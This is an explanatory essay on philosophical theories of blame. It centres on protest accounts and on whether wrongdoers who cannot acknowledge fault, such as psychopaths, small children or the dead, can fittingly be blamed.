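# Protest accounts of blame that do not require the wrongdoer's reply

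## Blame, uptake and the wrongdoer who cannot reply

Blame is a response to someone who has done wrong, or whose attitudes or character one finds morally bad. When a friend passes on a secret, for example, the person who confided in her may feel resentment, tell her off, or quietly stop confiding. Philosophers want to know which of these reactions blame consists in, and when it is appropriate. According to protest accounts, to blame someone is to protest against what their conduct implies about the victim's moral standing, that is, the victim's status as someone whose interests and claims others must take into account. Angela Smith and Matthew Talbert, two of the main defenders of these accounts, hold that such protest can be appropriate even when the wrongdoer will never acknowledge anything, or is incapable of doing so. That claim first concerned human beings, especially psychopaths, but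 it now also bears on AI systems, which can do harm and may be unable to take in any complaint about it.

People say that a hurricane is to blame for a wrecked harbour, or the cat for a broken vase, and mean only that it was the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) sets this causal sense aside, as nearly all philosophers do. Coates and Tognazzini, in *The Contours of Blame*, give the example of a dead battery that is to blame for someone's late arrival at work. It would be odd to expect an apology from the battery.

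### Strawson and the reactive attitudes

Most recent work on blame goes back to a lecture on free will that the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson gave to the British Academy in May 1962. Some philosophers, whom he called pessimists, thought that if earlier events determine everything people do, nobody deserves blame. Optimists answered that blame would still serve its purpose of steering behaviour. Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, thought this answer left out something vital, and he looked for it in what it is like to deal with other people.

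If a man treads on someone's hand by accident while trying to help, it may hurt just as much as if he does it out of contempt. But the injured person will feel a resentment at the contemptuous act that they will not feel at the accident. The difference lies in the man's quality of will, which is the regard or disregard for others that his conduct expresses. Strawson used the term "reactive attitudes" for the emotions with which people respond to the good or ill will shown in conduct. They include resentment, indignation and guilt, as well as gratitude, which plays little part in the debate about blame. Resentment is the reaction of the person wronged, indignation is the reaction of someone who sees another person wronged, and guilt is what the wrongdoer feels on recognising the wrong as their own.

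All of these rest on a demand that people show one another a reasonable degree of goodwill, and how much is reasonable depends on their relationship. Mason (2013), in *Attitudes, Reactive*, moves the injury to a crowded bus, where a stranger steps on a passenger's toe, and then asks the reader to imagine a spouse doing it instead.

Strawson noticed that resentment gives way to two kinds of plea. "He was pushed" and "He didn't know" imply that the man did not fail to show goodwill, though others may still demand it from him. If the plea is that he is only a child, or gravely mentally ill, it implies that others should not demand goodwill from him for the time being. Gary Watson, a philosopher who developed Strawson's ideas further, later called the first kind excuses and the second kind exemptions.

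Strawson thought that people tend to take an "objective attitude" towards someone exempt, seeing him as a person to manage, treat or train. They may still feel fear, pity and even some kinds of love towards him, but not resentment. They can fight him or talk to him, but they can't quarrel or reason with him. Strawson allowed that this attitude can mix with ordinary involvement, and that people sometimes take it towards normal adults as a rest from the strain of being involved with them. Much of the later debate is about whether he was right to link resenting someone so closely with being able to quarrel with them.

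### Four families of theory

Strawson said little about blame as such, but his successors have written about it at length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on blame sorts their theories into four families.

Some philosophers think blame is a judgment about the wrongdoer, for instance that she has shown ill will or, in Michael Zimmerman's image, that she has a new debit in her moral ledger. Critics reply that an accomplice may judge his partner's crime wicked without blaming him, and feel only admiration for how well he carried it out.

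Others, most prominently R. Jay Wallace, take blame to be an emotion: resentment or indignation towards someone else, or guilt when one blames oneself. George Sher objects that people blame Nero for the burning of Rome while feeling little or no emotion.

A third family of accounts explains blame in terms of the blamer's desires and intentions. The best-known is T. M. Scanlon's theory of changed relationships. On his view, to blame a friend is to judge that her conduct has damaged the friendship and to adjust one's own attitudes and plans to match, perhaps by no longer trusting her with secrets. Wallace objects that this "leaves the blame out of blame".

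Functional theories identify blame by what it does, so different feelings or acts can count as blame in different circumstances. One example is Smith's definition of blame as a challenge to a claim about the victim's standing. Another is the communicative account, which holds that blame is a message to the wrongdoer and that only someone able to answer the message can properly receive it.

### Uptake, and the ability to give it

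Uptake is the response that blame seeks from a wrongdoer, usually a sincere acknowledgment of fault shown in guilt, apology or amends. Brink and Nelkin, in *The Nature and Significance of Blame*, retell an example from Michael McKenna, who pictures blame as a move in a conversation. Leslie tells a prejudiced joke, and Daphne, in blaming Leslie for it, addresses Leslie about it. Leslie gives uptake by admitting the offence, apologising and asking for forgiveness. Philosophers differ on what counts as uptake. Miranda Fricker thinks that blame aims at remorse in particular, while McKenna counts a wider range of replies as intelligible, including an attempt by the accused to justify what they did. Strawson had already described the central case in his remarks on forgiveness. He wrote that to ask for forgiveness is partly to admit that others might properly resent the attitude one showed, and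 partly to disown that attitude.

Uptake requires more than hearing the blame. An offender who understands it but shrugs it off has not given uptake, and neither has one who apologizes only to end the conversation.

A wrongdoer may fail to give uptake for several reasons. A stubborn offender could acknowledge the wrong but refuses, while a dead one could have done so when alive. People who lack moral competence, the ability to recognise moral considerations and respond to them, could not give uptake even if they were alive and listening. Young children and psychopaths are the usual hard cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on blame, they can act in ways that most people would call cruel. Philosophers remain divided over whether they can earn moral blame for such acts or merely give others reason to protect themselves.

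Moral competence is an ability, while quality of will is what an agent's conduct expresses on a given occasion. They are easy to confuse because both concern how someone stands towards other people. A competent person can act with contempt, but philosophers disagree about whether someone without competence can do so in the sense that matters for blame. Brink and Nelkin think that we sometimes see ill will in a small child and rightly decline to blame the child for it.

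### Attributable acts and accountable people

A disagreement between Susan Wolf and Gary Watson in the 1990s produced a distinction that nearly everyone in this field now uses or disputes. Wolf criticised the idea that people are responsible for whatever comes from their own values. A man might act cruelly, endorse the cruelty, and have the values he has because of a traumatic childhood. His acts express his real self, but Wolf thought that tracing them to that self amounted to holding him responsible in only a superficial way. She thought he was fully responsible only if he had been able to form his values in the light of what is true and good.

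Watson agreed that something was missing but denied that what was there was superficial. In his terms, an act is attributable to someone when it expresses who they are and where they stand on questions of value. Levy's *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* defines a person as accountable for an act when it is fair to impose sanctions on them because of it. Accountability involves other people, who make demands and respond badly when someone flouts them. It also raises questions of fairness, because such responses burden the person who receives them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, which Talbert himself revised in 2024, quotes Watson's thought that "squalid circumstances" may have made it overwhelmingly hard for a person to learn respect for the standards that others apply to him. That might be a reason to go easier in holding him to account, but his cruelty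 would still be attributable to him.

Some philosophers hold that there is only one kind of responsibility. For those who distinguish two kinds, who can be blamed depends partly on which kind blame involves. If resentment is a way of holding people to account, a wrongdoer with no moral competence seems a poor object for it, but the same wrongdoer may be a suitable object if resentment responds to what an act reveals about the agent.

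### Blameworthy, fitting, useful

A teacher once humiliated a pupil in front of the class. Forty years later the teacher has advanced dementia, and the pupil still resents him. People who hear the story might say there is no point in blaming him any more, which could mean any of three things.

It could mean that he is not blameworthy. That depends on whether what he did was wrong and whether he was responsible for it. On the view that Brink and Nelkin favour, he is blameworthy if he had a fair opportunity to avoid the wrong and failed to take it. A fair opportunity requires a sufficient grasp of the norms and enough control over the situation. Later changes to his memory do not affect whether he is blameworthy.

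Or it could mean that the pupil's resentment does not fit. A response is fitting when it is correct as a response to what its object is like, as fear fits danger. Fear of a harmless spider is unfitting even if it keeps someone out of a dangerous cellar. Brink and Nelkin define being blameworthy as being someone whom it is fitting to blame. Arguments should still separate fittingness from blameworthiness, because what a response fits depends on what it contains, and philosophers disagree about what resentment contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on responsibility compares several proposals. For Peter Graham, resentment involves the thought that its object has violated a moral requirement of respect. Gideon Rosen adds the thought that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer, and Jada Twedt Strabbing the thought that he could have acted with a better will. These added thoughts may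 well be false of a person incapable of seeing what was wrong, in which case resentment that contains them would not fit. Resentment might fit such a person if it contained less, such as only the thought that he acted with ill will. There could also be more than one emotion called resentment, one of them fitting and another not.

The remaining possibility, and probably what most people would mean about the teacher, is that blaming him would do no good, because he will not remember or change. Strawson regarded this as a separate matter. He wrote on the pessimists' behalf that the usefulness of blame in regulating conduct was "not even the right sort of basis" for blame as people understand it. Stephen Darwall later named this thought "Strawson's Point", which Mason explains as the claim that a desirable effect is the wrong kind of reason for holding someone responsible. Usefulness and desert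 can differ, since blaming an innocent person might deter others very well and blaming a guilty one might achieve nothing.

Not everybody leaves usefulness out. Derk Pereboom, who doubts that anyone deserves blame in the traditional sense, would keep some blaming practices for the sake of protecting potential victims, mending relationships and helping wrongdoers improve. Manuel Vargas justifies the practice as a whole by its tendency to make people better moral agents. And those who take fittingness as basic still need to say when to act on it. For Brink and Nelkin, that someone is blameworthy supplies a pro tanto reason to blame them: a reason that counts in favour but that other considerations can outweigh. Blaming may cost too much, or the victim may have forgiven. The would-be blamer may be a hypocrite, in which case philosophers say that he lacks "standing to blame", meaning his eligibility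 as a critic. (The victim's moral standing is a different thing.)

### The target and the addressee

At a staff meeting, a manager mocks a cleaner's accent and walks out. One of his colleagues tells the people still in the room, including the cleaner, that he had no business speaking to her like that. The manager is the target of the remark because it protests his conduct. The addressees are the people in the room, since the colleague is seeking their acknowledgment. They can give it by agreeing that what he did was wrong, and the cleaner can hear them agree. If the colleague had said the same thing to the manager's face, he would have been both target and addressee.

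*Holding others responsible* quotes Watson's description of responsibility as a relation with three places, in which someone "is responsible to others for something". Besides the victim, the "others" may include the whole moral community, the people who hold one another to moral demands and can acknowledge that a wrong was done. Political protesters often address this wider community. Brink and Nelkin mention the demonstrations against President Trump's travel ban, where many marchers probably did not expect Trump himself to respond.

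Much blame seems to have no addressee. People blame others silently or from far away, and they blame the dead, as when someone condemns Neville Chamberlain for trying to appease Hitler. McKenna and Fricker treat unspoken blame as derivative of spoken blame. Watson suggested that resentment is "meant to be expressed", though he admitted that it is hard to say in what sense this is true. Brink and Nelkin, by contrast, think private blame is as central as any other kind.

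In nearly all these examples, the target could have answered at some time. Chamberlain could have read his critics, and the manager might have gone home and felt ashamed. If the manager had been unable to feel ashamed, and no one could ever have brought him to see what was wrong with mocking the cleaner, the people in the room could still have agreed that she deserved better. But it is unclear what is left of blame if its target can never answer.

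## The view that blame is addressed to the wrongdoer and needs someone able to answer

In "Responsibility and the Limits of Evil", Gary Watson called the reactive attitudes "incipient forms of communication" and argued that they lose their point when their target has too little moral understanding, as a small child does. He thought that scolding a child often works, but that resentment addresses a complaint and a demand to someone, and a small child is not yet able to receive them. Wang (2021), in *The Communication Argument and the Pluralist Challenge*, takes Watson to be claiming that blame aims at a kind of moral communication and loses its point when it does not fit that aim.

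### The argument from communication

Watson, Stephen Darwall and David Shoemaker have each defended a version of this thought. Coleen Macnamara, in *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency*, reconstructs what their versions share and calls it the argument from communication. By blame she means resentment and indignation, whether or not anyone voices them. The argument runs:

1. A morally responsible agent is eligible for blame.
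2. Blame has an addressee, and the addressee is the person blamed.
3. Only someone capable of uptake is eligible to be an addressee.
4. Uptake of blame requires moral competence.
5. So a morally responsible agent must have moral competence.

Macnamara compares eligibility for blame to having the minimum qualifications for a job, which are not enough to get the job. An adult who has done nothing wrong is eligible, and so is a guilty one whom nobody should blame because the consequences would be terrible.

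A stronger claim is that blame has an addressee, a particular person whose response it seeks. A radio bulletin is for anyone who listens, but a mother's demand that her children clean their rooms is addressed to the children. If their grandmother overhears it and cleans the rooms herself, the demand has not achieved the response it sought. Macnamara thinks resentment likewise seeks acknowledgment from the wrongdoer, which nobody else can give on his behalf.

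She argues that an addressee must be capable of uptake by analogy with other roles. A groom has to make a promise and a teacher has to convey information, so people who can't do these things are not eligible to be grooms or teachers. Likewise, an addressee's role is to give uptake, which in the case of blame involves guilt. Someone who feels guilty about an act not only classifies it as forbidden but also appreciates emotionally that it was wrong and that this matters. That appreciation requires moral competence.

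The philosophers who use the argument disagree about which abilities uptake requires, because they disagree about what blame communicates. Watson thinks blame is a demand for reasonable regard, which the wrongdoer must be able to understand. Darwall adds that the wrongdoer must be able to recognise the blamer's authority to make the demand and to hold himself to it. Shoemaker thinks the blamer also urges the wrongdoer to feel what the victim feels, which requires empathy. Wang (2022) explains in *How Blame Functions* that Shoemaker would accept empathy with a stand-in, such as a caregiver who mimics the victim's response.

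Macnamara, in *Taking Demands Out of Blame*, doubts that blame is a demand. One of her examples is a graduate student with a paper due in twenty hours and three library books to return. Her roommate is going to campus anyway but refuses to take them, only because she doesn't feel like it. The student's resentment seems apt, yet the roommate had no duty to do the favour, so resentment is not always a response to a broken moral requirement. The argument from communication can still succeed however this dispute is settled, because all the parties agree that uptake includes guilt, and that is enough to make moral competence necessary.

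### How an unspoken emotion can be a message

People often keep their resentment to themselves. Scanlon concluded that blame, because it is a change in the blamer's attitudes, is not communication or even the beginning of it. Telling someone off is communication and may be pointless if they cannot appreciate its force, but on Scanlon's view that is no objection to blaming them. If he is right, one could properly blame, in private, someone who would never understand a reproach.

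Macnamara thinks Watson's word "incipient", which was meant to deal with this difficulty, mostly draws attention to it. She replies instead that "communication" can mean either an act of communicating or the thing communicated. In her example, a neighbour's "No Trespassing" sign is already a message while it is in the garage, and he sends the message by putting the sign on his lawn. She argues that unspoken resentment, like the sign in the garage, is a message that has not been sent.

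For this to work, Macnamara has to say what makes something a message. A "No Trespassing" sign represents passers-by as keeping off the lawn, and its function is to get them to keep off. This function does not depend on what anyone has in mind. Macnamara uses the etiological theory, which explains what a thing is for by the history of things of its kind. An effect is a function of a thing if earlier things of its kind had that effect often enough, and if this partly explains why such things exist now. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood and so helped their owners survive and reproduce. Similarly, people go on making "No Trespassing" signs because enough walkers have respected them.

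Resentment represents someone as having done wrong. A wrongdoer who feels guilty represents himself in the same way, so he has come to share the content of the victim's resentment. A defender of this view still has to show that resentment has the function of producing this guilt.

The evidence that resentment produces guilt is thin. Macnamara cites psychological research suggesting that at least six emotions, including anger and fear, have their own facial expressions, and that a frightened face tends to frighten the people who see it. She admits that she has no comparable evidence that resentful faces produce guilt. The only finding she reports about angry faces is that they produce fear, which is not an acknowledgment of fault. She relies instead on ordinary experience, in which resentment often provokes more resentment but sometimes makes the wrongdoer feel guilty, when it is apt and he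 restrains his defensive instincts.

She also needs guilt to help explain why people still feel resentment. She proposes that guilt leads to apology and amends, which repair relationships and so hold the moral community together. People learn to care about moral values by growing up in such a community, and only people who care about those values feel resentment when someone flouts them. This is a plausible conjecture about history, but resentment might equally have lasted because it frightens people into behaving better. The etiological theory allows something to have several functions, so that explanation would not refute hers, but it would make hers less necessary.

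If Macnamara is right about the function of resentment, it belongs to resentment as a kind, whoever the target is, just as a diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping. She can therefore say that every instance of blame is addressed to the wrongdoer. But this does not show that there is anything wrong with resenting a person who can't feel guilt. She still relies on the claim about roles to show that.

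### An open letter

Macnamara agrees that blame seeks something from bystanders too. On her account, indignation also serves to prompt other people to join in the condemnation, which itself strengthens the community. She therefore likens blame to an open letter, such as one to a politician published in a newspaper. The letter is still addressed to the politician, however many other people read it.

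In the staff meeting, the colleague who spoke up for the cleaner was talking to the people still in the room. Macnamara could accept that his words were addressed to them, but she would say that his indignation was addressed to the absent manager, with the people in the room as its wider audience.

Some protest theorists think that blame may be a way of seeking acknowledgment from the moral community alone, as when people today blame slaveholders who died long ago. Macnamara answers that a blamer's purpose can vary while the function of blame stays the same, just as propping a door open with a stapler does not change what staplers are for. She also does not think that the desire built into an emotion readily changes with the emotion's target. Fear makes a person want to run from a charging gorilla even though running is the wrong thing to do. Similarly, resentment might still include a desire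 for the wrongdoer's acknowledgment after the victim has given up hope of getting it.

She also has an argument that does not depend on functions. Blaming someone is a way of holding him responsible, and she takes holding someone responsible to be something one person addresses to another. She thinks it would be odd if people could hold a wrongdoer responsible by communicating only with others who had done nothing wrong. This may be less odd than she suggests. A public inquiry can hold a minister responsible in a report addressed to parliament, though the minister can read the report and reply.

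### A promise to a donkey

Wrongdoers often fail to acknowledge blame, and people do not usually conclude that blaming them was improper. In Matthew Talbert's example, concentration camp prisoners surely blamed their guards, with little prospect of moving them. If blame can be proper in that case, it might seem equally proper when the wrongdoer is incapable of responding.

Macnamara thinks this inference mistakes a symptom for the problem. She borrows a distinction from J. L. Austin, who studied acts that people perform by speaking, such as promising, and how they can go wrong. Austin imagined someone who promises a donkey a carrot without intending to give it one. The promise is insincere. It is also what he called a misinvocation, because the speaker has used a procedure on a party it does not suit; a donkey cannot receive a promise. If the speaker intended to hand over the carrot and later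 did, the promise would no longer be insincere, but it would still be a misinvocation.

On this view, blaming someone who is incapable of uptake is a misinvocation, because he is not eligible for the role that blame gives him. His failure to apologise is only a symptom of the mistake. A stubborn offender may also refuse to apologise, but blaming him does not involve this mistake, because he is capable of uptake. A small child may behave better after a scolding, but resentment towards the child would still be a misinvocation.

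Watson drew a similar line between people who won't respond and people who can't. He observed that a Nazi or a Mafioso occasionally genuinely returns to morality. Such a person has cared about some people and some values all along, and that limited concern can grow. Watson supposed that a psychopath has no such concern to return to. He stressed that addressing a moral demand to a psychopath makes no sense, regardless of its effects or chance of success.

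The main question is whether people who can't answer blame are ineligible for it or merely very bad at receiving it. Macnamara concedes that a full defence would need a theory of what makes people eligible for roles, and she offers only preliminary remarks. Her example of the groom may be too convenient, because no marriage takes place if he can't promise. Resentment can occur without the wrongdoer doing anything in return, just as a person can write and address a letter to someone who can't read.

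Macnamara's view also implies that blaming the dead is a misinvocation, because they are incapable of uptake, though many people see nothing wrong with it. She replies that resentment is backward-looking as well as forward-looking. It represents someone as having shown ill will, which can be true of a person who has since died. She suspects that people who find blame of the dead unobjectionable are noticing that it is accurate about the past. She adds that such cases are poor tests, because those who can show ill will can normally also answer for it. The same reply would cover the teacher with dementia. But if accuracy about the past is enough to make blame seem acceptable, then blaming a psychopath should seem acceptable too, provided that psychopaths can show ill will. She would have to deny that they can, or else say that blaming them is right in one respect and wrong in another.

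### Fricker's paradigm

Miranda Fricker (2014) makes communication central to her account of blame but does not claim that all blame is addressed to the wrongdoer. In *What's the Point of Blame?*, she expects any strict definition of blame to be uninformative because blame takes so many forms. She instead starts from a simple case she regards as basic and tries to explain other forms by their relation to it.

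In Fricker's example, neighbours promise to look after someone's dog for a weekend and then neglect to walk him. The owner comes home and tells them, with feeling, that they are at fault. Fricker calls this Communicative Blame. Its point is to make the neighbours feel remorse, which Fricker defines as a pained understanding of the wrong they have done. If it succeeds, the neighbours and the owner come closer to agreeing about the matter. They may also come closer because the neighbours persuade the owner that she is making too much of it.

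Communicative Blame can sometimes reach people who do not yet see what they did wrong. Fricker takes from Bernard Williams the idea that blame may work "proleptically", by treating the wrongdoer as if he already recognised a reason that he has so far ignored. If he wants the blamer's respect, being treated this way may lead him to start recognising that reason. Uptake can therefore begin before he fully grasps the wrong, but he must at least care about being someone whom the blamer respects.

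Two friends hear on the news that pay talks for French lorry drivers have failed. One blames the management and the other blames the union leaders. Neither is upset, and nobody in France will hear them. Fricker treats this as a derivative form of blame. The friend who blames the management is accusing it on behalf of the drivers, who she thinks would be entitled to make the accusation themselves. Each friend is also trying to persuade the other, so their conversation still aims at shared moral understanding, even though both are bystanders. Fricker explains silent blame as an accusation that someone holds back because making it would be dangerous or do no good, just as people may hold back a warning.

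In *Minimalist Blame*, a more recent draft lecture, Fricker (2025) says that Communicative Blame communicates an accusation of fault. She pictures a bus passenger who sees somebody fail to offer a seat to a person who needs it more. The passenger registers that this is inconsiderate and thinks no more about it. She has judged the other person to be at fault but has not blamed him. To blame him, she would need to judge from what Fricker calls the "Active Accusatory Stance", a set of dispositions such as those to confront, question or avoid a culprit. Blame of this kind opens a case for the wrongdoer to answer. It need not involve emotion, although Fricker earlier thought that an accusation needed some feeling to get the wrongdoer's attention.

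Her model is Mr Knightley's reproach to Emma in Jane Austen's novel for a cruel joke about Miss Bates. Emma tries to laugh it off and suggests that Miss Bates did not understand. Knightley replies that Miss Bates understood perfectly. He grants that there is something ridiculous about Miss Bates, but reminds Emma that she is also poor and likely to become poorer. By the end, Emma asks herself how she could have been so cruel.

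In the lecture, Fricker makes a stronger claim about value than in the earlier paper. She now holds that practices of blame deserve their place only in so far as they tend to produce mutual moral understanding. She applies this test to practices as a whole, so an accusation that never reaches the wrongdoer does not count against the practice, though the accusation itself may be "largely a waste of energy".

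Fricker is therefore more relaxed than Macnamara about blame that gets no answer, but she still restricts who can be blamed. A cook may find fault with a blunt knife, but unless she is being playful she does not accuse it, since a knife does not act and could not feel the force of an accusation. For human beings, Fricker requires that others could reasonably have expected the wrongdoer to understand the moral significance of what she was doing. Fricker meant to exclude people whose culture gave them no means of understanding it, but the condition would seem to exclude psychopaths too, if they are as incapable as Watson supposed.

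### Targets without moral competence

If the argument from communication is sound, resentment towards a target without moral competence is always misplaced, however cruel the act seems and however many people share the resentment, because a sympathetic audience is no substitute for the missing addressee. The premises do not specify what sort of thing the target is, so the conclusion would hold for a toddler, a psychopath or a machine, so long as it could not feel guilt.

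People could still take Strawson's objective attitude towards the target, say how terrible the harm was and comfort the victim. But they couldn't properly resent the target as someone who owes them an acknowledgment.

One way to resist this conclusion while still thinking of blame as communication, which Macnamara points out, is to argue that resentment seeks a response that takes less than moral competence. She does not say what that response would be. Perhaps it could be simply to stop, which many creatures without any sense of guilt can do. But a wrongdoer who stops only because he finds complaints tiresome has not given the victim what she seems to want.

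The other way is to deny that communication is blame's only function. Wang defines blame by a cluster of functions, including communication, protest and signalling one's commitment to a norm. His proposal keeps the argument but lets its requirements vary with context, in line with Manuel Vargas's suggestion that a person may be a responsible agent in some contexts and not in others. But if protest is one of blame's functions, blaming a psychopath might succeed as protest while failing as communication. Showing that this failure makes the psychopath ineligible for blame would then require a further argument.

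## Angela Smith on blame as a challenge to a claim about the victim's standing

The idea that resentment is a form of protest came out of a puzzle about forgiveness. In *Articulating an Uncompromising Forgiveness*, Hieronymi (2001) asks how anyone can forgive a wrong without downplaying it. The victim must still believe that the act was a serious wrong, that the wrongdoer is a member of the moral community from whom others can expect better, and that nobody ought to treat her that way. If she tells herself that these things happen all the time, she is downplaying the wrong. If she decides that no one could expect better of him, she has lowered her opinion of him instead of forgiving him. But the same beliefs seem to justify her resentment, so it is hard to see how she can keep them all and reasonably stop resenting him.

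### A wrong that nobody has marked as one

Hieronymi answers that resentment rests on one more judgment. She thinks that a wrong "makes a claim", namely that people may treat the victim in this way, if nobody has apologised for it, punished it, condemned it or otherwise marked it as a wrong. By resenting that claim, the victim protests against it, and her resentment marks the wrong even if nothing else does. Resentment involves more than agreeing that one has suffered a wrong, just as fearing a dog involves more than agreeing that it is dangerous.

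Hieronymi thinks an event can make a claim only if it has an author, because an action reveals what its author thinks is important. She cites Jeffrie Murphy, who compared moral injuries to messages such as "I count but you do not". The manager who mocked the cleaner's accent in front of his colleagues treated her as someone he was free to mock, even if he had no general opinion about cleaners. If she had slipped on a wet floor instead, she might have been hurt much more, but nobody would have made a claim about her.

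Hieronymi uses a comparison with marriage vows to explain how a past claim could still threaten someone. A woman whose husband leaves her will probably come to see their vows differently, even if she still believes that he meant them on the day. Later events can change the significance of an earlier one without changing what anybody meant at the time, and an apology can do this for a wrong. The threat is different from the risk that the wrongdoer will do it again, since a victim can accept his apology as sincere and forgive him, yet still not trust him in similar matters.

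Hieronymi admits that her account is metaphorical, and she deliberately leaves open whether the claim threatens the victim's worth, the relationship or something else. Some philosophers, including Jean Hampton, seem to think that only weak people feel threatened by someone's low opinion of them. Hieronymi replies that respecting people includes caring what they think, so a victim who doesn't care about the wrongdoer's opinion has stopped taking him seriously. Her reply is more convincing when the contempt comes from a friend than when it comes from a mugger.

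On this account, the victim resents the claim rather than the person who made it. She can therefore resent what he did without wanting him to suffer, and may simply want him to apologise. But an apology may not be enough, because Hieronymi thinks the meaning of a wrong depends partly on how other people see it, so the wrongdoer can't cancel that meaning alone. If the people around the victim still look down on her, she may reasonably need some public acknowledgment before she can forgive him. If they support her strongly, she may be able to forgive him even if he never repents. Hieronymi's account therefore already gives bystanders a part in answering a wrong, although its subject is forgiveness and she does not develop this point into a theory of blame.

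### Smith's definition

Angela Smith offers such a theory in "Moral Blame and Moral Protest" (2013). She describes blame as a way of protesting against false claims about "our own moral status or the moral status of others". Her account therefore covers the indignation of onlookers as well as the resentment of victims. Macnamara quotes the full definition, which comes to this:

1. The blamer judges that someone is blameworthy, meaning that this person has attitudes that impair her relations with others.
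2. The blamer modifies her own attitudes, intentions and expectations towards that person.
3. She does so as a way of protesting against the moral claim implicit in the person's conduct, which means registering the claim and challenging it.
4. The protest implicitly seeks moral acknowledgment from the blameworthy person "and/or" from others in the moral community.

Suppose a woman stops confiding in a friend who passed on one of her secrets. If she stops only because she has learnt that the friend can't keep secrets, she is taking a precaution. If she stops because she refuses to accept that her friend was free to gossip about her secrets, she is protesting. Her behaviour might look the same in both cases, but she is blaming her friend only in the second.

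A person can register a claim without challenging it. A cynic may notice that the manager treated the cleaner as if she did not count, but let that claim stand because he thinks this is simply how managers are. It also matters that the claim is false. And if the friend was talking in her sleep, she made no claim about anybody's secrets, so there is nothing to protest against.

The protest can take many forms, from a public rebuke to a cold shoulder. (Some critics doubt that a resentment nobody ever hears about can be a protest at all.)

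### What Smith adds to Scanlon

The first two parts of the definition come almost unchanged from T. M. Scanlon's theory of changed relationships. As Coates and Tognazzini explain, Smith argues that a person can recognize that a relationship is impaired and adjust to it without blaming anyone. She thinks blame also requires protest.

George Sher holds that blame combines the belief that someone acted badly with the desire that he had not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on blame, Angela Smith objects that a mother whose son is blameworthy for a crime may have this belief and this desire without blaming him.

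The mother's case is also a problem for Scanlon's account. She may recognise that the crime has damaged her son's relations with her and with everyone else, and change her plans accordingly, perhaps by visiting him in prison every week and worrying about him more than she used to. She has adjusted to an impaired relationship, but it would be odd to call this blame. Scanlon could reply that these are not the adjustments that the son's attitudes make appropriate. He would then have to explain which adjustments count as blame. Smith can answer that they are the ones by which the mother challenges what her son did.

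In his earlier work, Scanlon tied moral criticism to an implicit demand that the person criticised justify himself. He moved away from this idea in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), where he set out his account of blame. Smith did not follow him. She held that blaming always involves asking something of somebody, and she remarked that it might be misleading to go on calling her view "Scanlonian".

Smith's appeal to protest also helps explain how we blame strangers. Sher objects that most people whose cars are stolen do not know the thief, so there is hardly a relationship for the theft to impair. The owner can still protest the theft, even though she has little in the way of a relationship to adjust. Smith nevertheless keeps Scanlon's idea of impairment in her definition of "blameworthy", so her account has some of the same difficulties as his. Susan Wolf points to hot-headed but loving families,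 whose members blame one another without thinking that anything is wrong with their relationships. A brother who shouts at his sister for eating his dinner is surely protesting, but on Smith's definition he isn't blaming her unless he thinks that her attitudes impair her relations with others. Smith could probably drop impairment from the definition without losing anything important to her theory.

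### Primary and secondary aims

Smith thinks that blame "embodies a desire" for acknowledgment, primarily from the wrongdoer. It can also have "a secondary aim", which is recognition by the wider moral community. Someone who confronts the manager in front of everyone at the next staff meeting may have both aims. Smith also allows that sometimes only the community's acknowledgment is at issue.

Macnamara points out that the chapter can be read in two ways. Seeking acknowledgment might be part of protesting, or protest and acknowledgment might be two separate aims of blame. If they are separate, the blamer might succeed in protesting by challenging the claim, even if nobody acknowledges anything. Macnamara thinks her argument holds either way, because as long as blame aims to communicate at all, it matters whether the addressee can give uptake. This seems right, but when the addressee is the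 community, its members usually can.

### The slaveholders

Smith's main example of blame addressed only to the community is that of people today blaming the slaveholders of the American South before the Civil War. The slaveholders' conduct implied that some human beings could be property, and no slaveholder is alive to take this back. The blame is therefore addressed to living people, though its target is the slaveholders. Smith holds that people who blame them want "continued acknowledgement, on the part of the moral community", of the slaveholders' wrongs.

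The word "continued" matters because a community has to keep acknowledging a wrong, and may do so halfheartedly or stop. Smith can use this point to answer an objection based on Hieronymi's account, on which a wrong stops being a threat once something effectively marks it as a wrong. Laws and schoolbooks have by now marked slavery as a wrong many times over, so there may seem to be nothing left to protest against.

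Many people seem to have thought this had happened in Bristol. Jefferson (2024), in *Blaming the dead*, discusses the statue of Edward Colston, a seventeenth-century slave trader and philanthropist who had wanted the city to remember him with a yearly sermon in its cathedral. On 7 June 2020, less than two weeks after the murder of George Floyd, a crowd pulled the statue down and pushed it into the harbour. While the statue stood, the city was still honouring Colston, which is nearly the opposite of marking his slave trading as a wrong. Although the crowd's protest was about Colston, only living people could respond to it.

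Jefferson contrasts Colston with Aristotle, who defended slavery in his *Politics*. Most people think Aristotle was wrong but feel little need to make a point of it. She thinks this is because nobody now suffers from the effects of ancient Greek slavery, whereas descendants of the people enslaved in the transatlantic trade still suffer from its effects. This fits the protest account well. If protest answers a claim that still threatens someone, it should be more common where people still live with the consequences.

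Jefferson is more interested than Smith in what blaming the dead does for the moral agency of the living. But she has given up her earlier suggestion that it deters people by making them worry about how later generations will judge them. The crowd in Bristol was not trying to deter anyone from slave trading. On Jefferson's present view, they were acknowledging the enormity of what had been done to enslaved Africans, which is close to what Smith thinks such blame is for.

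Jefferson agrees that people blame Colston's admirers, but she thinks this also involves at least a minimal blame of Colston himself. If he had done nothing wrong, there would have been no reason to blame anybody for honouring him. So on her view, even if the crowd's real target was the living people who wanted to keep the statue, the crowd was blaming Colston too.

Other cases fit Smith's explanation less well. In David Lodge's novel *Thinks…*, Helen discovers that her late husband, Martin, was repeatedly unfaithful to her. She writes in her diary that she would divorce him if he were still alive. She wants Martin to answer for his adultery, which he can't do, and isn't looking for the community to agree that adultery is wrong. Jefferson thinks her blame is fitting but pointless as an attempt to communicate, and that this makes her situation tragic. Smith's "and/or" allows for Helen's case,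 since it lets blame seek acknowledgment from the wrongdoer alone. But Helen did not come to want acknowledgment from other people when she could not get it from Martin.

### Macnamara's objections

Macnamara first suggests that she and Smith may both be right, since the desire within blame could vary while blame's function still includes getting acknowledgment from the wrongdoer. The argument from communication depends only on the claim about function.

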